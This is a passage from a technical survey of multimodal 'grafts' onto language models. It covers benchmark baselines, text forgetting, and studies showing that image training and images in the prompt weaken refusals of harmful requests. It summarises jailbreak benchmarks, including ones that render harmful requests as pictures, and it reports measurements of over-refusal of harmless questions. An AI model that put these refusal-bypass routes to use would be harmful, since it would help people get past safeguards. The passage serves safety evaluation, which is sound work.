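For yes-or-no questions, accuracy is a better measure than F1 when testing a model without the image. F1 combines the share of the model's "yes" answers that were right with the share of the objects present that it found. If half the correct answers are "yes", a model that always says "yes" gets an F1 of 66.7 and one that always says "no" gets 0, though both have an accuracy of 50%. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* reports F1 scores on POPE without the image of 10.5 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 49.8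 for a version of LLaVA-OneVision. The two models may be equally poor at telling which objects are present without the image, and differ only in how often they answer "yes".

### Correcting a score for the text baseline

GLM-5.2's results on MMMU-Pro illustrate the correction. Guessing scores 12.2%, and the model scores 42.3% without images and 56.8% with them.

1. The score with images is 56.8 − 12.2 = 44.6 points above guessing.
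2. Without images the model is already 42.3 − 12.2 = 30.1 points above guessing. That is 67% of the 44.6 points.
3. The images add the other 14.5 points.
4. Text alone left 100 − 42.3 = 57.7% of the questions unanswered or wrong. The images' net contribution is 14.5 / 57.7 = 25% of that remainder.

The last figure is useful for comparing results when baselines differ. It is 36% for GLM-5.3 on the same benchmark, but only 21% for GLM-5.2 on the original MMMU, although the raw score there is much higher, at 71.4%.

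These are all net figures. The gain would also be 14.5 points if adding the image corrected 20% of the answers and spoiled 5.5%, so it is worth keeping each question's answer from both runs. Lee and colleagues did this for GLM-5.3 and got a 95% confidence interval of 18.5 to 23.6 points around its gain of 21.0.

Unreadable answers can make the benefit of images look smaller than it is. On MMMU, the scoring program found no answer in 10.1% of GLM-5.2's replies with images, compared with at most 3% without images, and replaced each missing answer with a random choice. If those choices were right at the expected guessing rate of 26.4%, the model got 76.5% of its readable answers right, five points above its official score. The unreadable replies probably came from harder questions, so they probably lowered the score by less than five points.

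*Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) warns against reading too much into counts of individual questions that don't need an image. It examines MMStar, a benchmark whose makers had already removed questions that language models could answer without the image. On 303 of its 1,500 questions, or 20.2%, a group of models was exactly as accurate without the image as with it. But the two accuracies still matched by coincidence on 17.0% of questions when the answers given without the image had nothing to do with the questions.

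Training can also teach a model to exploit the wording of benchmark questions. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) describes training a text-only Qwen2-7B on part of a benchmark's text and testing it on the rest. Its accuracy rose by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench and 13.1 on CV-Bench, both of which use questions generated from templates. It learned little on MMMU, although GPT-4o correctly answers 52.3% of that benchmark's multiple-choice questions without the image. A developer who trains on data resembling the benchmark should therefore measure the baseline on the finished graft, using a blank or mismatched image if the backbone is frozen.

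### Why a frozen backbone gives identical text output

A frozen backbone processes a text-only prompt exactly as it did before the graft, because every layer has the same weights and receives the same input. Text benchmark scores therefore stay the same, provided the chat format, numerical precision and sampling settings don't change.

This no longer holds if an added module acts on text, as ordinary LoRA does, or if full training changes the backbone's own weights. Either may make the model worse at text but won't necessarily, so its text ability has to be measured.

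Even a graft described as frozen should be checked against the original model by comparing their next-token probabilities on a few dozen text prompts. The probabilities should agree to within rounding error. *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (Cuervo, Seto and colleagues, 2025) reports that DiVA's developers described using a frozen Llama 3 8B, but the released model seems to derive from Llama 3.1 8B and its weights differ from that model's. On written questions, DiVA averaged 3.0 points below Llama.

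The guarantee also no longer holds once the conversation includes an image, even an irrelevant one. Li, Lin and Pei (2024), in *Multi-modal Preference Alignment Remedies Degradation of Visual Instruction Tuning on Language Models*, added random photographs to MT-Bench, a set of written questions whose answers GPT-4 grades out of 10. InstructBLIP, which has a frozen Vicuna backbone, scored 4.73, compared with 6.17 for Vicuna-7B without a photograph. The comparison is loose because InstructBLIP uses an older Vicuna than the one they tested, but the 1.4-point gap suggests that image tokens can interfere with tasks unrelated to the image.

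Image-LoRA, which acts only at image positions, keeps the guarantee for text-only prompts. Luo and colleagues confirmed this on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems without images. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL to locate things in screenshots and compared three versions:

| Version | GSM8K accuracy | Problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untuned | 25.55% | 337 |
| Image-LoRA | 25.55% | 337 |
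| Ordinary LoRA | 24.79% | 327 |

The equal scores follow from the design and would hold for any text benchmark. The drop with ordinary LoRA is only ten problems, which could easily be chance, so it isn't much evidence that LoRA harms mathematics. The fine-tuning was also brief, on a thousand screenshots. A score of 25.55% is low for this model family, so the test settings may have kept all three versions from working through the problems properly.

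### What training the backbone has cost

Early results on forgetting were mixed. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Instruct-Tuned Large Multimodal Models* (2023) compared LLaVA models with their Vicuna backbones on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. At 13 billion parameters, LLaVA scored 55.0 and Vicuna scored 55.8. The scores were 56.1 and 59.0 at 33 billion, and 62.6 and 62.5 at 65 billion. MMLU mainly tests knowledge, though, and a model can keep its knowledge while getting worse at conversation.

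MT-Bench shows a clearer loss. Li and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 5.99 on the text questions, compared with 6.57 for its backbone and 6.17 for the smaller Vicuna-7B. The 7B version of LLaVA-1.5 lost less, scoring 5.87 against 6.17 for its backbone. The paper's introduction gives the 13B model's score as 5.92, but that figure comes from the run with irrelevant photographs. Each score comes from a single run over 160 replies, so a difference as small as the one between 5.99 and 5.92 is not meaningful.

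The loss also depends on the backbone and the task. In *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning*, Ratzlaff, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested three LLaVA models on eight text tasks. The one built on Mistral did worse than Mistral on seven of them, while the two built on Vicuna matched or beat Vicuna on most. All three lost accuracy on GSM8K and gained on CommonsenseQA, which asks everyday questions. For each model, Ratzlaff and colleagues examined 20 questions that the LLaVA version got right and the original language model got wrong. They judged that a picture could have conveyed the relevant knowledge for 60% of these questions, such as one asking where cars usually travel at very high speeds.

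They suggest that stronger language models lose more text ability, since Mistral was better than Vicuna to begin with. Two backbones are too few to establish that, and the LLaVA data may have disturbed Mistral more because of how Mistral had been trained.

Images may not be the main reason a model follows instructions less well after this training. *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that Llama 2-Chat 7B got worse at following instructions after fine-tuning on LLaVA's data, and also after one of two kinds of text-only fine-tuning. Narrow training data can evidently cause this loss without images, so a developer has reason to suspect the style and variety of the training answers as well as the images.

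### Spoken and written versions of the same question

For speech, we can measure what the graft loses directly by asking the same question in writing and aloud. Cuervo and colleagues define the text-speech understanding gap as the original language model's accuracy on written questions minus the speech model's accuracy on spoken ones. Part of the gap is forgetting, meaning that the model got worse at written questions. The rest is what they call misalignment, meaning that the model answers the spoken version of a question differently from the written one.

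The table shows their averages over six multiple-choice tests, where guessing would score 33.3%. SALAD is their own method, applied to Qwen2.5 models. The last row is for a separate speech recogniser that passes its transcript to an unchanged language model.

| System | Written questions | Spoken questions | Total gap, in points | Gap on written questions alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DiVA | 75.7% | 52.6% | 26.1 | 3.0 |
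| GLM-4-Voice-9B | 69.9% | 63.4% | 20.1 | 13.6 |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | 69.2% | 53.7% | 17.8 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 78.4% | 76.7% | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| SALAD-7B | 82.2% | 75.4% | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| SALAD-3B | 76.9% | 72.0% | 4.6 | −0.5 |
| Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B | same as the original | 79.4% | 2.2 | 0 |

GLM-4-Voice lost most of its accuracy through forgetting. DiVA and Qwen2-Audio kept most of their text ability but couldn't apply it to speech. Freezing the backbone would have prevented the forgetting but not the failure to apply text ability to speech. The plain pipeline has the smallest gap, so anyone who needs only the spoken words should compare a new graft with it before going further.

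Cuervo and colleagues give the guessing rates but no results with silence or a mismatched recording. This omission matters less for spoken questions, because a silent recording removes the question itself. It matters more when the question is written and the recording is the evidence, as in "How does this speaker feel?", because a model that calls every speaker neutral would give the same answer to silence.

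### Remedies

Adding text-only examples to the training data is the oldest remedy, and its results have been mixed. LLaVA-1.5's data included 40,000 text examples, yet its MT-Bench score fell. In the 2023 scaling study, mixing in text raised the 33-billion-parameter LLaVA from 56.1 to 58.6 on MMLU, close to Vicuna's 59.0. But it lowered the model's score on Vicuna-80, a set of 80 open-ended questions, from 85.3 to 80.3.

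The style of the training answers also matters. *Bridging Writing Manner Gap in Visual Instruction Tuning by Creating LLM-aligned Instructions* (2025) reports better MT-Bench and AlpacaEval scores when the model being trained first rewrote the image-training answers in its own style. LLaVA-7B's MMBench score also rose from 64.3 to 66.6 with these answers, but only to 64.4 when a different model rewrote them.

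Li and colleagues found similar results. They had LLaVA-1.5-13B write four answers to each of about 5,000 questions about images, and Gemini graded them. They then trained the model with direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the better answer relative to a worse one. Its MT-Bench score rose from 5.99 to 6.73, above Vicuna's. Training instead on answers that Gemini wrote for the same data lowered the score to 5.01.

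As a check on the grades, they swapped the better and worse answers in half of the pairs, which leaves no information about quality. The score was still 6.26, so some of the improvement must come from something other than the preferences, perhaps chance variation between runs. A higher MT-Bench score also doesn't prove that the model regained the particular abilities it had lost.

Merging needs no training at all. Ratzlaff and colleagues moved the Mistral-based LLaVA's weights a small way back towards the original:

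W_merged = W_graft + α · (W_original − W_graft)

They applied this only where the two sets of weights differed most. (Their printed formula reverses the subtraction, so a positive α would move the weights away from the original.) A merging weight of 0.1 recovered most of the lost text performance and improved three of five vision tasks. Larger values brought text performance closer to the original but worsened vision performance.

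Distillation from the original model attacks forgetting during training. Cuervo and colleagues trained the adapter and the whole language model on mixed sequences of speech and text, with the loss

L = α · L_distillation + (1 − α) · L_next-word

As in Ultravox's training, the distillation term compares next-token probabilities, and the reference here is the unchanged original model. Without distillation (α = 0), more training on audiobooks and online speech made spoken and written answers diverge further, but with it they converged and the model forgot less. Across these runs, misalignment alone explained 75% of the variation in accuracy on spoken questions. Forgetting explained only about 5% of the remaining variation, so a speech graft with perfect text scores may still answer spoken questions poorly.

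SALAD's text scores are the best evidence for distillation, but the project used 141,612 hours of natural speech, far more than a small budget allows. For most grafts it makes more sense to freeze the backbone or restrict LoRA to the new tokens, which avoids forgetting on text-only prompts entirely. Distillation is the better choice when the backbone has to change for text as well.

### Abilities that need matching training data

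A language model's abilities may not carry over to the new input, even if the model is kept intact. GLM-5.2 can compare two written descriptions, but its graft, trained on single images, was poor at comparing pictures.

Speech models have similar gaps. Audiobooks and online recordings contain little science, and after training on them SALAD-3B answered 65.5% of the spoken questions in OpenBookQA, a science test. Cuervo and colleagues sorted web text into 128 topics, measured where the model's predictions for speech and text differed most, and generated speech mainly for those topics. This synthetic speech amounted to 1% of the natural speech. The OpenBookQA score rose to 76.7%, compared with 71.9% when they chose the text at random. On StoryCloze, a test of choosing the right ending to an everyday story, the score rose only from 75.5% to 75.8%.

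Training data that matches a task doesn't always teach a general skill, though. Lee and colleagues trained the GLM-5.2 projector on 1,000 jigsaw examples, where the model chooses the missing piece of a picture. Accuracy on new examples from the same source rose from 42.4% to 81.6%, but on BLINK's jigsaw questions it rose only from 50.7% to 56.7%. The gain also depends on the language model. Training on examples of matching the same part on different objects, such as the ears of two animals, raised GLM-5.2's accuracy from 23.7% to 40.3% but Qwen3-32B's only from 26.6% to 28.1%. GLM-5.2's gain may not all come from learning a new skill, because its accuracy on BLINK's 13 other tasks rose by 7.4 points during the same training.

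### What the benchmarks leave out

Most of these tests are multiple choice, so they don't measure how well a graft describes a picture in its own words. When the picture is missing, they also count a lucky guess as correct and "I can't see an image" as wrong, though a user would usually prefer the second reply.

These benchmarks also don't cover long conversations well. Someone may share one photograph and then ask about unrelated things for an hour, with the image tokens still in the context. MT-Bench with a random photograph tests this only partly, because each conversation has just two turns. None of these benchmarks is built around harmful requests either, so a grafted model can pass them all and still refuse fewer harmful requests than the original model did.

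## Testing refusals after the language model's weights have been trained

A graft whose backbone stays frozen refuses typed requests exactly as the original model did. If LoRA or full training has changed the weights that process text, refusals may have weakened, and a developer has to test them. The test consists of three runs over the same harmful requests:

1. The original language model gets the requests as text.
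2. The graft gets the same text without an image.
3. The graft gets the same text with an image.

If r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the harmful-answer rates in these runs, the total change splits into two parts:

r₃ − r₁ = (r₂ − r₁) + (r₃ − r₂)

The difference r₂ − r₁ is the effect of training on the rate for text prompts, and r₃ − r₂ is the effect of adding the image. With hypothetical rates of 5%, 20% and 35%, training and the image would each account for 15 points. A study that skipped the second run would find only the total rise of 30 points, and could not tell how much of it came from the changed weights and how much from the image.

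The split isn't exact, because training can change a model's replies to image prompts more than its replies to text. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model on deliberately harmful data with pictures of faces. The model's misalignment score rose from near zero to 41 on text questions and 71 on questions with images. The formula would count the extra 30 points as an effect of the image, although training produced them. (The two sets of questions also differed, which may explain part of the gap.) A fourth run, which tests a second graft with a frozen backbone on text with images, can help by showing how images affect the replies when the original weights are unchanged.

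Everything else has to stay the same between the tests before and after training, including the chat format, the judge and the system prompt, which is the standing instruction placed before the user's message. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reports different harmfulness scores for the same unmodified model in different experiments, and attributes this to the different system prompts used.

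The results also depend on which requests are used. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that fine-tuned models could behave safely on AdvBench, a common set of about 500 harmful instructions, and still answer other harmful requests. The paper's replacement set, DirectHarm4, contains harmful requests without any tricks, which a well-trained model should refuse easily. Each run should also include harmless requests, to measure over-refusal.

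### Llama 2 Chat before and after image training

Lee, Kim and colleagues carried out the first two runs for *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (2024). They are a different group from the one that built the GLM-5.2 graft. They started from Llama 2 Chat 7B, which Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests, and followed the LLaVA-1.5 recipe, which trains the whole language model in its second stage.

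Before training, they checked the questions and answers with Llama Guard 3, a classifier of harmful text, and the pictures with an image classifier. They removed every example that either classifier flagged. They also used Llama Guard 3 to judge the replies in the tests.

SorryBench consists mainly of direct harmful requests, while WildJailbreak imitates the ways real users try to get around refusals. XSTest includes 250 harmless questions, many with alarming wording. Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison with Vicuna 7B as the backbone.

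| Measure | Llama 2 Chat, original | Llama 2 Chat, graft | Vicuna, original | Vicuna, graft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful answers, SorryBench | 6.5% | 26.2% | not given | not given |
| Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | 10.9% | 58.1% | not given | not given |
| Harmful answers, both sets | 10.4% | 54.4% | 11.6% | 58.7% |
| Refusals of harmless questions, XSTest | 68.0% | 19.6% | 27.3% | 25.3% |

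The combined rate appears to give WildJailbreak a weight of about 88%, so the rise to 54.4% mostly reflects prompts designed to get past refusals. On SorryBench, the graft gave harmful answers to about one request in four, up from one in 15, a smaller but still serious increase.

The filter makes it unlikely that openly harmful training examples caused the rise, but it can't rule this out. Any kind of harm that Llama Guard 3 misses could have stayed in the training data and also gone uncounted in the replies. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* reports that three older moderation tools flagged only 4% to 17% of 100 explicitly harmful instructions, while GPT-4 gave all 100 its highest harmfulness score.

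Some of the refusals lost in training were mistakes. The original Llama 2 Chat refused 68.0% of XSTest's harmless questions. It also gave few harmful answers partly because it refused so readily.

How overcautious Llama 2 Chat 7B was depends on the setup, though. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) also tested it on XSTest, and the paper's figures imply that it refused only 31.6% of the harmless questions. Different system prompts or ways of recognising a refusal could explain the gap. Lee and colleagues' main text describes a keyword search for refusals, while their appendix describes a check by GPT-4.

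The Vicuna results suggest that the loss of over-refusal doesn't fully explain the rise in harmful answers. Vicuna's harmful-answer rate rose by 47 points, slightly more than Llama 2 Chat's, while its refusals of harmless questions fell by only two points. But Lee and colleagues report identical figures for this Vicuna-based model and the released LLaVA-1.5-7B, so the two are probably the same model. If so, the Vicuna comparison used unfiltered data.

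Ordinary text benchmarks did not reveal the problem with refusals. Llama 2 Chat and the graft both averaged 51.4% on seven tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and languages. Mathematics fell slightly, from 17.8% to 16.3% on GSM8K, while general knowledge rose from 55.7% to 58.6% on TriviaQA. Testing refusals would have taken very little time compared with training, since the safety evaluation took about a minute on four A100 processors and the training took about six hours on four H100s.

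### The 96% rate on image benchmarks

Lee and colleagues also tested the Llama 2 graft on three safety benchmarks with images. Its harmful-answer rate was 96.4% on MM-SafetyBench, which combines requests with related pictures; 96.0% on SIUO, which combines pictures and text that are harmless separately; and 97.6% on FigStep, which turns a harmful request into a picture of its words.

The image benchmarks behind the 96% rate have no "before" figure, because Llama 2 Chat can't take images. Their requests also differ from those in SorryBench and WildJailbreak, so the increase from 54% to 96% isn't the difference r₃ − r₂. The experiment therefore doesn't support the conclusion that training raised the rate from 10% to 54% and images then raised it to 96%.

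The figure is also hard to accept as a measure of harm, because it leaves only 4% of replies for refusals, safety advice and misread images combined. The same model averaged 64.3% on ordinary multiple-choice tests of image understanding, so it must misread some images.

The judge, Llama Guard 3, may be part of the explanation. According to the appendix, it received the prompt and the reply as text, and it may flag a reply for discussing a dangerous subject even if it gives no real help. It does separate refusals from answers, because versions of the graft with safety tuning on images scored below 4%. The 96% is therefore good evidence that the graft hardly ever refused, but weaker evidence that nearly every answer was harmful.

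LLaVA-NeXT, Phi-3-Vision and MiniCPM-V 2.6 averaged between 90.5% and 97.7% on the same benchmarks, so these tests and this judge barely distinguish one untuned model from another. A developer could get a rough baseline by typing out the words in the FigStep pictures and giving them to the original language model. People should also read a sample of the replies to check how many of the flagged ones are really harmful.

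### More answers to everything?

Zong and colleagues gave the original models and the grafts the same text, without images. They counted a reply as an answer if it contained none of the refusal phrases on a fixed list. The table gives the share of requests answered, except in the last column, which gives the share of XSTest's harmless questions answered minus the share of its 200 harmful questions answered. A higher number in that column means the model better separates harmless questions from harmful ones.

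| Model | AdvBench | XSTest, harmful | XSTest, harmless | Difference, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna-7B | 3.3% | 9.5% | 74.0% | 64.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6.5% | 26.5% | 91.2% | 64.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, cleaned data | 5.8% | 22.5% | 83.1% | 60.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, LoRA | 10.6% | 31.0% | 88.0% | 57.0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.4% | 5.5% | 75.2% | 69.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.1% | 10.0% | 85.2% | 75.2 |
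| LLaVA-1.5-13B, cleaned data | 1.7% | 6.5% | 83.2% | 76.7 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 0.0% | 3.0% | 68.4% | 65.4 |
| MiniGPT-v2, LoRA | 19.0% | 16.5% | 88.8% | 72.3 |

Zong and colleagues' results agree with Lee and colleagues' in direction but not in size. Without an image, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 6.5% of AdvBench requests, while Lee and colleagues reported a harmful-answer rate of 58.7%. The scoring methods are unlikely to explain the gap, because the lower figure counts every reply without a refusal phrase, which usually gives a higher rate than looking for harmful content. The difference in requests is a more likely reason. When Zong and colleagues added a short phrase that pushed the model to agree, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 78.3% of the AdvBench requests. But its backbone, Vicuna-7B, had already answered 69.4% of them, so most of that weakness was inherited.

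On XSTest, training raised the share of questions the 7-billion-parameter model answered by 17 points for both harmful and harmless questions, so it separated the two kinds as well as Vicuna did. The larger LLaVA and MiniGPT-v2 separated them slightly better than their backbones did. With so few questions, differences of a few points could be chance. Still, the results look more like a general shift towards answering than a lost ability to recognise harm.

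The two studies disagree about how often LLaVA-1.5-7B refuses XSTest's harmless questions. Zong and colleagues' figures imply 8.8%, while Lee and colleagues report 25.3%. Their figures for Vicuna nearly agree, at 26% and 27%. Until someone applies the same judge to both sets of replies, it remains unclear whether training made LLaVA-1.5-7B less overcautious.

Zong and colleagues also tested how much harmful training data contributed to the loss of refusals. Llama Guard flagged 247 examples in LLaVA's data, or about 0.04% of LLaVA-1.5's 665,000 conversation examples. After retraining without them, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 22.5% of the harmful XSTest questions, down from 26.5%. Its backbone, Vicuna, answered 9.5%. The 13-billion-parameter model fell from 10.0% to 6.5%, two questions above its backbone. Cleaning the data is worthwhile, but it left most of the smaller model's loss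 in place.

LoRA didn't protect refusals. On the original data, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 10.6% of AdvBench requests after training with LoRA, compared with 6.5% after full training. On the cleaned data, the rates were almost equal, at 6.0% and 5.8%. Zong and colleagues conjecture that LoRA learns more readily from a small number of harmful examples. MiniGPT-v2, which also used LoRA, answered 99 of the AdvBench requests, while its backbone, Llama 2 Chat, answered none. Refusals therefore still need testing when training changes fewer weights, unless text bypasses the added matrices entirely.

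### Other pairs and newer models

In *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow*, Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues (2024) compared three vision-language models with their backbones: LLaVA-1.5 with Vicuna 13B, Qwen-VL-Chat with Qwen-Chat 7B, and InternLM-XComposer2 with InternLM2-Chat 7B. They took 40 questions from an existing collection, five for each of eight prohibited uses. They used each question alone and with each of four jailbreak prompts, which are texts written to get past refusals, for a total of 200 queries. Each backbone answered the queries as text, and each vision-language model answered them once with a related photograph and once with a plain white image, which produced 1,800 replies.

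The researchers read the replies themselves and labelled them as refusals, neutral, harmful or not applicable. These labels avoid counting every failure to refuse as harmful. On a sample of 100 replies, the researchers' agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.674, where 1 is perfect. Some of the prohibited uses are also debatable, such as political campaigning and unqualified financial advice, which are listed alongside violence and malware.

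All three vision-language models gave harmful answers more often than their backbones. For LLaVA, the increase over Vicuna was 27.5 points with jailbreak prompts and 6 points without. The 6-point increase amounts to only two or three replies in 40.

Pantazopoulos and colleagues think the models most likely forgot their earlier safety training. They point out that LLaVA's training data weren't collected to teach refusals. But they never ran the vision-language models without an image. A white image still puts image tokens in the prompt, so their comparison measures r₃ − r₁, the combined effect of training and input. According to the appendix, Qwen-VL-Chat also started from Qwen, not Qwen-Chat. If that means the version without chat training, the Qwen comparison isn't a before-and-after test.

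The backbones in these three studies all date from 2023 or early 2024, and results for later models are harder to interpret. *Text2VLM* (2025) tests LLaVA and VILA models on five datasets. On all but the medical dataset, the models refused poorly even when the prompts contained only text. Without results for their backbones, it is unclear whether the models inherited this weakness from them.

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) reports much higher refusal rates for newer models. On clearly harmful text without an image, Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 90.7% of requests and Qwen3-VL-2B refused 85.6%. A vision-language model can therefore refuse most harmful text after extensive training. These rates don't show how much that training changed refusals, because that comparison would require the original language models' results on the same requests. They also provide little evidence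 about a graft trained only briefly.

### Middle layers and partial freezing

To find out where training affects refusals, Lee and colleagues gave harmful questions to Llama 2 Chat and to the graft. They measured the cosine similarity between the two models' vectors at the last position in each of the 32 layers. It was close to 1 in the early layers, about 0.5 in layers 6 to 14, and about 0.2 in the deepest layers. Earlier research had identified layers 6 to 14 as "safety layers", which help a model recognise and decline harmful requests. The two models' vectors in these layers already differed noticeably after 400 of about 10,000 training steps.

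This is weak evidence about cause. Each layer works on the previous layer's output, so a changed weight in layer 3 alters the vectors in layer 10 even if layer 10's weights stay the same. Differences therefore tend to build up with depth. The comparison also used only harmful questions. If harmless questions gave the same curve, that would show that training had changed the model in general, with no special effect on refusals.

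The freezing experiment is more informative because it changes the training itself. Lee and colleagues kept one block of layers fixed while training the others on the image conversations.

| Layers frozen | Harmful answers, text | Harmful answers, images | Refusals of harmless questions | Accuracy on image tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 58.6% | 97.3% | 25.1% | 64.3% |
| 0 to 5 | 65.3% | 98.4% | 21.3% | 65.1% |
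| 6 to 14 | 41.3% | 91.5% | 27.4% | 65.2% |
| 15 to 31 | 61.6% | 97.9% | 26.1% | 48.3% |

Harmful answers decreased only when layers 6 to 14 were frozen, and this didn't lower accuracy on images. The number of frozen layers can't explain the difference, because freezing the top 17 layers didn't reduce harmful answers. Weight changes in the middle layers therefore seem to contribute to the loss of refusals.

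Changes to the middle layers don't account for most of the rise. Training without freezing those layers raised the rate by 48 percentage points from the original model's 10.4%, and freezing them prevented 17 of those points, or 36%. The layers below still change the frozen layers' input, and the layers above can learn to use the frozen layers' output differently. With Vicuna, freezing the same layers reduced the rate from 58.7% to 47.6%, preventing 24% of the rise.

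The first row of the table may contain the wrong figures. It should describe the same model as the main results, but it lists 58.6% and 25.1%, while the main results list 54.4% and 19.6%. All three of its refusal measures are also within 0.2 points of those for the Vicuna graft. If the rise is measured from 54.4%, freezing prevented 30% of it. Each result appears to come from a single run, and nobody has shown that the same layers matter in newer backbones.

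### Image data or any further training

Fine-tuning on text can also weaken refusals, even when the text is harmless. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* provides the closest comparison with image data because it starts from the same backbone, Llama 2 Chat 7B, in both cases. It fine-tunes one copy on Alpaca, a set of ordinary text instructions, and another on LLaVA's image conversations. GPT-4 rated responses as more harmful after both kinds of training, across 11 categories of request.

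Training on text alone can greatly increase harmful answers. After one pass over Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave highly harmful answers to 31.8% of requests. The unmodified model's rate was 1.8% in another experiment, but that experiment used a different system prompt, so the comparison is rough.

*Vaccine* (2024) concludes that harmless fine-tuning doesn't always weaken safety, and that the effect depends on the model and the data. For example, a model without safety training still couldn't give meaningful answers to harmful prompts after fine-tuning on SST-2, a dataset for labelling sentences as positive or negative. In such a case, a low score shows that the model can't answer well, but is little evidence that it refuses. By contrast, fine-tuning on LLaVA's data teaches a model to give long, cooperative replies.

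Much of the damage could come from training on hundreds of thousands of helpful answers and almost no refusals. The model may learn to answer more often, which would fit the equal shift on XSTest's harmful and harmless questions. But Alpaca differs from LLaVA's conversations in size, subject and reply length, as well as in having no images, so comparing the two can't show whether images do extra harm.

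A better experiment would train the same backbone twice on the same LLaVA conversations, once with the images and once with the captions and object coordinates that GPT-4 used to write the answers. Testing both versions on the harmful text requests, without images, would show how much training on images adds to the loss of refusals. Given the existing results, the text version would probably lose many of its refusals too. If it did, choosing different pictures would help less than adding examples of refusals to the training data.

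## How an image in the prompt changes refusal

The difference r₃ − r₂, between a finished graft's harmful-answer rates with and without an image, must come from the input, because the weights are the same in both runs. For a frozen backbone this is the whole effect. (Sound raises the same problem as pictures, but it needs its own tests.)

### A photograph, a blank image and no image

Liu and colleagues at Amazon's AWS AI Labs, a different group from LLaVA's developers, tested three models built on Vicuna: the 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA-1.5, and ShareGPT4V, which has the same architecture but was trained on better captions. The main test set, VLSafe, has 1,110 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless photograph that the model doesn't need in order to answer. The researchers sent every request in five forms. The table gives the share of replies that Llama 3.1 8B judged unsafe.

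| Input | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | ShareGPT4V |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request and photograph | 61.5% | 31.8% | 57.1% |
| Request and blank image | 56.9% | 38.5% | 52.4% |
| Request and photograph with added noise | 57.2% | 32.9% | 55.3% |
| Request and written caption | 5.5% | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| Request alone | 1.9% | 0.7% | 4.1% |

The last two rows, which the paper presents as results for the backbone, come from the finished models run without an image. LLaVA's developers had changed Vicuna's weights in training, so these are not results for the original Vicuna. The table therefore isolates the effect of the image but can't show how that training affected refusals.

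For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the photograph raised the unsafe rate by 59.6 points. A blank image raised it by 55.0 points, so the photograph's content can't be the main cause. Describing the photograph in words added less than four points.

In this test, "safe" means that the model refused. A harmless reply that misses the point of the request could therefore count as unsafe, so 61.5% is closer to the share of replies that weren't refusals than to the share that were harmful.

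The effect of an image also depends on the requests. On 330 prompts written to get past refusals, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe responses 12.7% of the time without an image, 21.5% with a photograph and 23.9% with a blank image. The image still made refusals less common, but by about 10 points instead of nearly 60.

### Do images put the model in unfamiliar states?

Liu and colleagues argue that refusal changes because the encoder and the language model were trained separately, so a prompt with an image produces internal states far from those in which the model learned to refuse.

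To check this, they took the vector at the last position of the prompt after the top layer, from which the model predicts the first token of its reply. They reduced these vectors to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the vectors vary most. In all three models, prompts with any kind of image lay in a different region from text-only prompts, with or without a caption. They did so even though image tokens can come to resemble text tokens in the deeper layers, as happened in the GLM-5.2 graft.

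The separate regions in the plots are weak evidence of a cause. Hundreds of extra tokens of any kind might move the vector, and the plots contain only harmful requests. Harmless requests with images probably move the vector in much the same way, and the model answers those well.

Reversing the shift is a better test. Cross-Modality Representation Manipulation, or CMRM, changes the vector at the last position in each layer while the model is running:

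h* = h + α · (h_text − h_blank)

Here h is the vector for the request with its photograph, h_text is the vector for the request alone, and h_blank is the vector for the request with an image that has no content. The number α sets the strength of the correction, and 1 worked well. If the shift causes the missing refusals, removing it should bring them back. Because the formula subtracts only the effect of an empty image, it should leave the information about the actual picture in place. (The paper's final version of the formula subtracts the difference instead of adding it, which would push the vector the wrong way. Its derivation gives the version above.)

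Liu and colleagues tried two forms of the correction. One computes the difference separately for each prompt. The other extracts a single direction per layer from a set of example prompts and applies it to every new prompt. The table shows unsafe rates on VLSafe with the original photographs, except in the last column.

| Model | No correction | One shared direction | Correction for each prompt | Request alone |
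| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.5% | 5.4% | 3.2% | 1.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 31.8% | 5.0% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| ShareGPT4V | 57.1% | 1.9% | 1.5% | 4.1% |

The per-prompt correction is a poor test when the image is blank, because h then equals h_blank and, with α = 1, the formula returns h_text, the state without an image. The shared direction is more informative. A direction taken from VLSafe alone also lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate on the other set of prompts, from 21.5% to 6.1%. In the main experiment, the shared direction lowered the model's ScienceQA score by about two points, and answers took 1% to 22% longer.

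These results show that moving the vector restores refusals, but they are weaker evidence about why the refusals disappeared. LLaVA refused nearly all the requests without an image and fewer than half with a blank one, so the difference h_text − h_blank also contains the difference between refusing and answering. Adding it may therefore push the model directly towards refusal. The corrected ShareGPT4V refused more requests with photographs than the uncorrected model refused without them, which suggests that this happens.

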